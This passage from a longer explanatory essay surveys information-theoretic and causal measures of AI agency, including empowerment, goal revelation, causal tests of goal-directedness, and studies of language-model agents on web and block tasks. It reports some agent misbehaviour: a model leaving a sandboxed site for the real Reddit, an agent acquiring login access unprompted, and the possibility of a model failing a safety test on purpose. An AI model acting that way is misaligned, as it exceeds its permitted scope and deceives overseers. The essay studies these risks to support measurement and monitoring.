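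Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never senses the result, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Many later versions count effects on the state of the world, whether or not the agent perceives them. A walker that can't tell the rooms apart therefore has 3 bits of empowerment under those versions and none under the original.

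An effect doesn't have to be useful to count toward an agent's empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash of light. The flash counts as long as the animal can see it.

Other variants change what counts as a message. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) uses whole ways of behaving, called skills, as the messages, so the agent can react to events while carrying out a skill. Empowerment is then the largest number of bits that the choice of skill can "broadcast into the future", and the paper trains agents to seek states where empowerment is high.

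None of these quantities depends on what the agent will actually do. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) explains that the usual methods for steering a machine by its empowerment use one set of action probabilities to measure its options and another to choose its actions. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) put such an agent in a block world like the game Minecraft, with no aim except to increase its empowerment. The agent rearranged the blocks into structures that depended on what its body could do.

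### What an agent actually does

To learn something about the agent as well as its position, we can measure the information its actual choices carry. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) calls this effective empowerment. At each state *s*, it is the mutual information between the agent's action *a* and a later state *s*⁺, given *s*:

*I*(*a*; *s*⁺ | *s*)

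The later state is a random number of steps ahead, and smaller numbers are more likely. The formula does not take a maximum over action probabilities, because the agent's own policy sets them.

Myers and colleagues designed an AI assistant to help people without having to guess their goals. It tries to increase the user's effective empowerment, for instance by moving an obstacle out of the way. They compare it to a good parent, who helps a child make decisions that matter instead of prescribing the best outcome. Effective empowerment is also easier to estimate than empowerment, because recordings show what a person did but not everything she could have done.

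The eight rooms show how much the two quantities can differ. The table also includes the mutual information between the tester's request and the room where the contestant ends up. The tester requests each room equally often, and whoever calculates the middle column doesn't see the request.

| Bits | Empowerment | From actions to outcomes | From requests to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
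| Always walks to room 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Steering | 3 | 3 | 1.72 |

The agent that always walks to room 1 could have gone to any room, but its actions never vary, so they carry no information about where it ends up. The random agent ignores the tester, but it still gets the full 3 bits because its actions determine where it ends up.

The steering agent visits all eight rooms equally often, so an observer who hasn't heard the request is 3 bits uncertain about where it will go. An observer who has heard it is still unsure whether the agent will miss (0.72 bits) and, in the 20% of cases when it does, which of the other seven rooms it will enter (0.20 × log₂ 7, or 0.56 bits). Hearing the request therefore removes 3 − 1.28 = 1.72 bits of uncertainty. The other 1.28 bits of variation in where the agent goes come from its mistakes.

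Only the last column isolates control that responds to a goal. It also avoids the problem with the lopsided benchmark. When the tester asks for room 1 in 90% of trials, the stone and the agent that always walks there succeed more often than the steering agent, but they still score 0 bits and the steering agent scores 0.35. The steering agent's score is lower than before because such predictable requests contain only 0.75 bits in total. Testers should therefore give all the agents they compare the same mix of requests.

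### A capable agent with no effective empowerment

A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position has an effective empowerment of zero, even if it beats everyone. Anyone who knows the program and the position already knows the move, so seeing it doesn't help them predict what happens next. The same is true of any agent that pursues a single goal without randomness.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) concludes that pursuing a goal and maximising the information in one's actions are opposite activities. Maximising information requires randomness, which an agent good at pursuing goals mostly avoids. A reliable agent can still have high effective empowerment if its goal changes from one trial to the next and the observer doesn't know the goal. An agent that always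 reached the requested room would score 3 bits in the table's middle column, but zero if the observer knew the request.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) objects that empowerment measures influence in only one direction, from the agent to the world. It proposes bi-predictability, which is the information that states and actions together carry about outcomes, divided by the total uncertainty in all three. In a test with a simulated running robot, monitoring based on this measure detected 89% of disturbances, such as changes in gravity, compared with 44% for monitoring the robot's reward.

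That is good evidence that the measure can detect a fault early, but it doesn't distinguish the random agent from the steering agent. If the state is the tester's request, both score one third (3 ÷ 9). Hafez and colleagues also say that a system has agency only if its state doesn't fully determine its actions. By this rule, the steering agent has agency because it sometimes goes to the wrong room, and it would lose that agency if it stopped making mistakes. It seems better to ask whether the agent would have acted differently with a different goal.

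### Estimating empowerment from text

Until recently, researchers calculated empowerment mostly for simple simulated worlds, where they could list the states. A language model that browses the web or answers customers sees text, which can describe the same situation in too many ways to list. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents a method for estimating effective empowerment from recordings of such agents.

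The method takes many examples of what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw some steps later. A small language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation should end up close together. The method then learns two scoring functions. The first takes only the earlier situation as input and is used to pick out the real outcome from a batch that also contains outcomes from other recordings. The second does the same task with the action as an additional input. If including the action makes the real outcome much easier to pick out, the action had a large effect.

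The difference between the two scores estimates, on a logarithmic scale, how many times more likely the outcome is when the action is known than when it isn't. For the random agent in the eight rooms, an observer gives the room the agent reaches a probability of 1/8 before learning which way it headed and 1 afterwards. The ratio is 8, and its logarithm is 3 bits. For the agent that always walks to room 1, the probability is 1 both times, so the logarithm is zero.

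Song and colleagues checked the method on two games for which they could calculate the answer directly. In one, a model moved around a small grid containing boxes, and in the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moved discs of different sizes between three rods. The estimates for different states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values, where 1 means that both put the states in the same order. The method was less reliable when a language model reworded the descriptions. The average estimate stayed close to the true value on the grid (0.155 bits against 0.134) but fell far below it in the Tower of Hanoi (0.025 against 0.295).

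In these games, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. An agent's effective empowerment on the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits without instructions to reason step by step. Adding boxes or discs lowered effective empowerment relative to the maximum the game allowed, so the agents were using less of the control available.

Song and colleagues expected this link partly because of a theorem by Myers and colleagues. It states that effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward if, among other conditions, rewards are spread evenly over all possible states. Real tasks rarely meet this condition. In Song and colleagues' version of the theorem, the reward also includes a bonus for acting unpredictably, so it doesn't guarantee success at the tasks themselves.

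### Websites and customer service

The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of imitation websites, and τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. The models tested on them date from 2024 and 2025, and today's best agents are far more capable.

On WebArena, Song and colleagues compared effective empowerment with discounted reward, which is lower when success takes more steps. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 in three of the four domains: a site for software developers, a copy of the forum Reddit, and the administration pages of an online shop.

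The results look less impressive when compared with plain success rates. These are the figures for OpenAI's three models on the Reddit tasks:

| | Success rate | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

o3 had the highest success rate but the lowest effective empowerment. It took more steps than GPT-4o to finish a task, which explains its lower discounted reward. But effective empowerment also ranked o3 below GPT-4o-mini, even though o3 did better on both success and reward.

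A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the Reddit tasks but had about as much effective empowerment as o3. In 41% of its attempts it left the imitation site, often for the real Reddit. Its actions had large effects on what it saw next, but in ways unrelated to its task.

In the fourth domain, shopping, effective empowerment was unrelated to reward. The tasks included finding the price range of a type of printer, which requires an agent to compare prices as well as find the right page. All the models had fairly high effective empowerment on the site, so Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning limited the models' performance more than control did.

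When Song and colleagues pooled the 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39. Levels of effective empowerment differ between websites for reasons unrelated to the model, so scores from different sites aren't comparable. Effective empowerment still did better than simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour is, the best of which reached 0.16.

For τ-bench, the pooled correlation was 0.71, but it came from only six points, with three sizes of Qwen2.5 each tested on airline tasks and retail tasks. If there were no real relationship, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur more than 10% of the time, and the same is true of the WebArena figure. The τ-bench correlation also provides little evidence about whether the measure can rank models. The measure put the three models in the right order on the airline tasks but reversed the order on the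 retail tasks, so most of the correlation seems to come from the difference between the two sets of tasks.

On the retail tasks, weaker models scored higher because they invented many kinds of invalid command. Each mistake produced its own error message, so anyone who knew the command could predict the message, and the method counted this as control. The weaker models behaved rather like the random agent in the eight rooms, whose actions determine where it goes but don't depend on what anyone asked for.

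Song and colleagues conclude that the measure is less informative when every model performs close to the lowest possible level. The models passed 3–7% of the retail tasks, and doing nothing passes about 4%. The airline results have a similar weakness, because the models passed 28–34% of those tasks, while Zhu and colleagues found that a program returning empty responses passed 38%. Agreement between effective empowerment and reward is weak evidence of capability if a program that does nothing gets a higher reward than the models.

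### Logging in

Effective empowerment may be more useful for finding when an agent gains control. Song and colleagues changed the shop's administration site so that an agent had to find and enter a username and password before it could do its task. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 attempts with a memory of its previous step, and in none of 20 attempts without it. GPT-4o-mini never succeeded.

The estimate rose sharply when GPT-4o entered valid details. Across attempts, it averaged 0.27 bits when the model typed a valid username or password and −0.09 bits when it typed an invalid one. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure partly reflects errors in the method. The difference was clear for passwords but not for usernames, which makes sense because a correct username doesn't open anything if the password is wrong.

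The benchmark gives no reward for logging in, so a tester who looked only at rewards would have missed the event. Song and colleagues suggest using the method to screen for agents that gain more access than their users intended. But it could miss the most reliable of these agents. If an agent always typed the right password on that page, typing it would score zero, because an observer would already expect the states that followed. A monitor might do better to estimate what the agent could do before and after logging in, which is closer to the original definition of empowerment.

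### Information from goals to outcomes

The errors on the retail tasks would matter less if the measure took account of what the agent was trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study such a measure, which they call goal revelation. It is the mutual information between a person's goal and everything that happens afterwards. The last column of the earlier table shows this quantity, with the tester's request as the goal and the final room as the outcome.

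They prove that goal revelation can't exceed the information that the person's actions carry into the future, which can't exceed her empowerment. For the steering agent, these three quantities are 1.72, 3 and 3 bits respectively. They also show that a person can have a great deal of empowerment without being able to achieve any of her goals.

In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant gives her seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals, and blocks everything else. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so she has eight options per step and an empowerment of 9 bits over the three steps. A second assistant freezes the switches and lets her reach any of the four goals, which gives her only 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the switches and block her from reaching her goals.

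Goal revelation avoids this mistake, since the switches reveal nothing about what she wants. But it can't detect a different fault. Suppose someone rewires a control panel so that every button does what another button should do. An observer can still work out from the result which button the person pressed, and so what she wanted, but she never gets it. The same problem appears in the eight rooms:

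| | Success | Information from requests to outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Never misses | 100% | 3 bits |
| Misses 20% of the time, always into the next room | 80% | 2.28 bits |
| Steering | 80% | 1.72 bits |
| Random | 12.5% | 0 bits |
| Always walks to the room after the one requested | 0% | 3 bits |

The agent in the last row never succeeds, but the request completely determines where it goes, so a tester who noticed the pattern could send it to any room by asking for the one before. Its score correctly measures how much the request affects the outcome, just as AIXI's reward-avoiding twin deserves credit for being able to affect its reward. But the score doesn't measure how well the agent serves someone who wants the room she asks for.

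The agent in the second row is also no better than the one in the third unless the user can exploit the pattern in the second agent's mistakes. Both agents are equally likely to fail a visitor who asks for one room and never returns.

Success does guarantee some information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a minimum for goal revelation from two figures that a company could get from its records: how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing, *p*, and how often they would achieve it by chance, *q*. If all the goals are equally likely, goal revelation is at least

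*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

For a success rate of 80% and a chance rate of 12.5%, this gives 1.72 bits. The steering agent scores exactly that because its mistakes are random, while the agent whose mistakes follow a pattern scores 2.28 bits. So a high success rate is evidence of control when requests are evenly spread, but a high control score isn't evidence that an agent succeeds at its tasks. The stone's high success rate on the lopsided benchmark doesn't guarantee any control, because the requests there aren't evenly spread.

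The measures agree more often in less contrived settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In 58% of them, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation. Picking a state at random would match only 2% of the time, so the agreement is stronger than their comparison to a coin flip suggests. But they had made every outcome a possible goal, so there were no useless switches to inflate the empowerment score.

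### Empowerment per joule

A machine may have a lot of control because it uses a lot of energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes dividing the information an agent's actions can carry by the energy they are expected to use. If walking to any of the eight rooms takes 10 joules, choosing equally among them gives 0.3 bits per joule.

The answer depends heavily on which energy use we count. Suppose the walker also uses 20 joules per trial to stay switched on. Counting this energy lowers its efficiency to 0.1 bits per joule. If we ignore this energy and the walker can also wait in the corridor without using any, its measured efficiency rises without limit as it moves less often. For example, a walker that waits in 99% of trials and otherwise walks to a random room sends only 0.11 bits per trial but uses 0.1 joules on average, which is 1.1 bits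 per joule.

Because actions that use no energy cause problems for the measure, Takahashi and Hayashi recommend counting all the energy used during a trial and reporting a system's empowerment for a given amount of energy. This avoids rewarding a machine for doing almost nothing. They also warn that results are comparable only if testers use the same time limit, the same rules for counting energy and the same precision in distinguishing outcomes. For comparison, they cite a physical benchmark of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature, far beyond any existing machine.

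The measure is intended to describe a body and its environment, not to score the program in control. The agent that always walks to room 1 would therefore get the same score as the steering agent if both had the same legs and used the same energy. But the recommended energy total includes computation, so a program that computed for longer before each step would lower the score without changing what the body could do. Including computation is still sensible for someone who pays for the electricity, and it accounts for energy use that ARC-AGI-3 ignores by counting only moves.

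### Many options or one good one

Song and colleagues raise an obvious objection to valuing options for their own sake: one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. Few people would prefer eight poor offers to one excellent one, even though choosing among the eight gives them 3 bits of empowerment and accepting or declining the excellent one gives them only 1 bit.

The best defence of empowerment as a measure of control is that options are valuable when we don't know what we will want. People keep a corkscrew for this reason, and Salge and colleagues treat empowerment as a proxy for preparedness. They accept that an agent guided only by empowerment won't pursue a goal that would leave it with few options. But once we know that someone wants a well-paid job, we should ask how likely she is to get one, and counting her other options adds little.

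The objection is therefore strong against empowerment as a measure of how well off someone is, but weaker against it as a measure of control. The person with eight offers has more say over where she will work. Likewise, a tester assessing how much harm a machine could do may not know its goals, so it helps to know the range of outcomes it can reach, even if most of them are harmless. But that range may come from the machine's position rather than its intelligence, as the king's comes from having servants.

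A more serious problem is that empowerment depends on which outcomes we count as different. If we recorded which foot a walker put through the door first, there would be 16 outcomes instead of eight, and the walker's empowerment would rise from 3 bits to 4. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or right hand, which makes no difference to the page but feels different to the reader. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is.

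The natural solution is to treat outcomes as the same if nobody cares about the difference between them. This gives up some, but not all, of the independence from goals that made empowerment attractive. For example, a tester can ignore which foot an agent steps with first without knowing which room anyone wants to reach.

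## Whether an agent would act differently if its actions had other effects

In the eight rooms, the random agent and the steering agent both have 3 bits of empowerment, and their actions carry the same 3 bits of information into the future. But only the steering agent is trying to get anywhere in particular. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that would tell them apart. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

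A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks it as well as any plug, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Filan's bottle cap also would not change if its effects were different.

The definition also works for Filan's Go player, whose side wins whatever the player does because Shin Jinseo is ready to step in. If the rules changed so that the side with less territory won, a player who knew about the change would play different moves, even if the result was still certain. The definition handles this case because it depends on whether the policy changes, not on whether the outcome does.

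### A mouse on ice

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first directly affects the second. An intervention is a change that an experimenter makes from outside the system to see what else changes.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the squares are icy, so it ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Going right succeeds if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

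0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left succeeds only 30% of the time, so the mouse goes right.

Each variable also has a mechanism, which determines how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, going right succeeds 30% of the time, so the mouse switches to going left. It also switches if the cheese is on the right as often as before but the ice makes the mouse slip 75% of the time. The experimenter therefore draws arrows to the policy from both the ice and the location of the cheese. These arrows run from the consequences of the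 choice back to the policy, which is the sign of an agent.

The experimenter still has to find out which of these things the mouse wants as an end in itself. She breaks the link between position and cheese, perhaps by feeding the mouse based on a coin toss. The mouse then stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means of getting cheese. She also breaks the link between the mouse's choice and its position. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been responding because of what its choice would lead to. The procedure labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as the goal of that decision.

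Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct graph under certain assumptions. The most demanding is probably that every agent responds to every change in the best possible way, which real mice don't do. They also give cases where the procedure fails, such as when it identifies a person and a robot who share a goal as a single agent. The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If she left out the cheese, the mouse's position would look like the goal.

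### Swapping the corridors

Suppose that each of the eight rooms has its own corridor, that the floor slopes toward corridor 1, and that the agent that always walks to room 1 does so by taking corridor 1 out of habit. The tester then swaps the far ends of corridors 1 and 3, keeps asking for room 1, and lets each contestant see where it ends up.

| Ends in room 1 when the tester asks for it | Before the swap | Just after | After many trials |
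|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 93% | 1% | 1% |
| Always takes corridor 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Steering | 80% | 2.9% | 80% |

Only the steering agent changes its route. If the habitual walker had wanted to be in room 1, it would have switched to corridor 3 and got back to 100%. Its behaviour before the swap would have been the same, so no amount of watching it in the original building could reveal whether it had a goal or a habit.

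A machine that looks up each request in a list to find which corridor to take also fails this test, because it keeps taking the wrong corridor after the swap. Block could reply with a much longer list, with a separate entry for every sequence of rooms the machine might already have ended up in. A machine using that list would adapt to the swap, so it would count as an agent even if it had no intelligence.

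### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes or no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure goal-directedness by degree. They also object that the earlier method leaves it unclear what makes a variable a mechanism, so two people could draw the same situation differently and disagree about whether it contains an agent. Their measure follows Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to something when this helps us predict what it does.

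In their example, cheese appears equally often on a mouse's left and right, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. Someone with no idea what the mouse wants would give each direction a probability of 50%. Someone who thinks it wants cheese can predict its behaviour better, but needs a way to assign probabilities without assuming that it always goes toward the cheese. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so they assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. The probability of each action is then proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures how strongly the goal guides the mouse. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, then a β of 0.69 gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 80%.

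Maximum entropy goal-directedness is the average log-probability that the best such prediction gives to what the mouse does, minus the figure for random choice:

(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) − log₂ 0.5 = 0.28 bits

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 1 bit, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that chooses at random scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they report the first two scores as 0.69 and 0.19.

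A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative, and the formula then correctly predicts every time that the mouse will avoid the cheese. Always missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always finding it, as with the version of AIXI that avoids reward. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a tester could make the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance. That seems worth doing if the tester wants to know whether the agent is working for or against what she wants.

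The worst behaviour scores as high as the best only if there is just one way to do worst. The table shows the scores in the eight rooms when the tester asks for each room equally often. In these scores, the corridor that each contestant goes down counts as its choice, even for the stone.

| Bits | Toward the requested room | Toward room 1 | Toward room 1, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 0 | 2.44 | 0.14 |
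| Always takes corridor 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.19 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering | 1.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Always walks to the room after the one requested | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The last agent never goes to the room the tester asks for, but it scores only 0.19 bits, because knowing which room it avoids still leaves seven rooms it could go to.

The stone's 2.44 bits are a more serious problem. "It wants to be in room 1" predicts very well where the stone will go, just as "it wants to block the pipe" predicts what the rock will do. The stone's score falls sharply after the swap, but a tester who never changed the building wouldn't notice. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a measurement applies only to the conditions in which it was taken, and suggest repeating it after interventions. Combining the two methods this way seems better than using either alone.

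The result also depends on which goals the tester considers. Any agent that never acts randomly gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward producing its own text would be uninformative. Easy goals provide less evidence. In a simulated grid with a cliff, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when the target grew from one square to four, because many more policies would have reached the larger target.

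### Do language models use the abilities they have?

An agent that often fails may be trying as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They measure it by

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance with the agent's abilities − random performance)

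Suppose the steering agent misses 20% of the time because it misreads the request. Then 80% is the best it can do, and its score is 1. If it reads every request correctly but misses 20% of the time because it doesn't try, it could have reached 100%, and its score is 0.77, the same as its success rate rescaled against chance.

Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10%. The researchers separately asked the model for the height of a single block to find out how well it could measure. They then simulated 10,000 towers to estimate how tall the model's tower would have been if it had measured as carefully in the tower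 task.

Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. In a harder version, the model had to build these towers while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with text from Wikipedia. The last task added measuring to all of this. Each model did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

Most models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have done so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built a poor tower without doing so. Conversation length doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one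 by one in a single conversation.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Encouragement helped only a little. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it did less well than it could have.

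These results depend on the short tasks showing what a model can do. If a model also tries less than its hardest when measuring a single block, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. A model might also stop measuring because its developers trained it to be brief, in which case it is pursuing a different goal rather than lacking one. The study left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept making up the environment's replies. The models it tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so today's models may behave quite differently.

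Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) later looked inside a model for an explanation of its mistakes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B walk through mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. They suspect it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having.

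They also trained a small network to reconstruct the model's representation of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, so many of the mistakes may come from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But with only four possible moves, some wrong moves would be right in an inaccurate maze by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one, which suggests that the reconstruction missed some of what the model had represented.

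### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

An agent that can pursue many goals seems to need some knowledge of how its world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this idea in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that an agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of an action's results never change. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and never acts randomly. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance.

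Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then work out the probability *P* that an action leads from one given state to another. The error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

On the mouse's ice, *P* is 0.75. If δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.065 for an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps and 0.020 for one that can handle 1,001 steps.

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose the mouse must try to go right 100 times, and its first move commits it to the goal of keeping its footing either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. A capable agent picks whichever is more likely. It bets on "more" when *r* is 50 and on "at most" when *r* is 90. It switches at about 75, which shows that the mouse has about a 75% chance of keeping its footing on each try.

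The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. To reach a room in one step, an agent needs to know which corridor is most likely to lead there, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices. Even a perfect score in the eight rooms therefore wouldn't show that a contestant has a world model in their sense.

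No existing agent is likely to meet the theorem's conditions for every long goal, but the method may work without them. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. Richens and colleagues still recovered a fairly accurate model, which improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or see only part of their environment. The model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate, and the agent's success rate must be more than half the best possible rate.

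The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table big enough to meet all these goals would also contain the information, so the theorem doesn't rebut Block's objection. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent would pass Kenton and colleagues' test. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than meeting new goals in the same one, because the agent must know what causes what.

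### Thermostats, moths and frozen systems

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, making the room colder still, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives the thermostat alone the highest score while the heater works normally, because the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts every switch. That score is useful for describing a working thermostat, but it is a bad guide to what will happen after a fault.

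Kenton and colleagues' definition seems to include natural selection, though they don't discuss it. Suppose birds eat the moths they can see, and soot darkens the trees. No individual moth changes colour, but after enough generations most moths are dark. If the birds had stopped eating moths, the soot would have made no difference, so the population's colour responds to the soot because colour affects survival. Selection doesn't satisfy the assumption that agents always respond in the best possible way, since it is slow and the moths may die out first. Anyone who thinks an agent must foresee the results of its actions will want a stricter definition, because selection responds only to results that have already happened.

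A program that developers train once and then freeze is like the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues say that the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't, because it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. This is reasonable for a program with one fixed response to each situation, but a language model can adapt without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares keeping experience in the text a model reads with using it to update the weights. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) reports that models did better in unfamiliar environments after exploring how those environments responded to their actions. The models that worked out the games in ARC-AGI-3 did something similar. Testers should therefore look for changes in behaviour rather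 than in the weights.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) describes a test similar to the corridor swap. The test takes a computing task that an agent can do and changes something the agent's strategy relied on, without telling the agent or changing the goal. The fall in the agent's success rate measures how badly it adapts. Training on altered environments improved performance on new tasks of this kind. A fall could also mean that the altered task is harder, so it would help to test an agent that knows about the change from the start.

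### Trying and being able

Capability is what an agent could achieve if it tried, while goal-directedness is how far its behaviour serves a particular goal. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task. When they also had to plan the towers, they did no better than models that were worse at building, so they had an ability they didn't fully use. But a model that measures blocks badly and still uses its abilities fully gets the top score for goal-directedness from Everitt and colleagues, even if its towers are poor.

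The prisoner in room 2 is an extreme case. She wants to be in room 5 and would walk there if she learned that her door was unlocked, so she passes Kenton and colleagues' test. Her maximum entropy goal-directedness toward room 5 is zero, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing can score above zero for a goal it cannot affect. Everitt and colleagues' formula is undefined for her, because it divides by the difference between her best possible performance and random performance, which is zero.

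A low success rate can thus mean that an agent lacks ability, power or interest in the tester's goal. Arghal and colleagues note that a model with other goals could also fail a safety test on purpose if failing helped it to achieve them. Giving the model a different task that needs the same ability would help to show whether it lacks that ability, but only if it has no reason to hide the ability there too.

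## Measuring the difference an agent makes

A charity that hires a fundraiser wants to know how much more money it will raise with her than without her. Her success rate doesn't measure this. If 40 of the 100 people she talks to donate, her success rate is 40%, but some of those 40 might have donated anyway.

The same problem arises in the eight rooms. The steering agent succeeds 80% of the time whichever room the tester asks for. With the stone in its place, the success rate is 1% when she asks for room 5 and 93% when she asks for room 1. The agent therefore makes a difference of +79 percentage points for room 5 and −13 for room 1.

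### What a control group is for

Nobody can observe what the same person does both with and without meeting the fundraiser. The charity could compare donations before and after it hired her, but Christmas might have raised donations in the meantime. It could compare the people she approached with the people she didn't, but a good fundraiser approaches people who look generous, and they might have given more anyway.

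Random assignment deals with both problems. If a coin toss decides who meets her, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including generosity. The gap between their average donations is an estimate of the difference she made. The people who don't meet her are the control group.

As with benchmarks, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise. The stone and the agent that always walks to room 1 differ by 7 points. With 100 trials of each, a tester's estimate of that difference would usually fall between 2 and 12 points.

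The result is an average, so it doesn't show which donors the fundraiser persuaded. It also depends on what the control group gets instead, just as optimisation power depends on the baseline.

### Asking for donations

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared an AI with professional fundraisers. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They randomly assigned people to a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral subject. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. Afterwards, each of the 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity.

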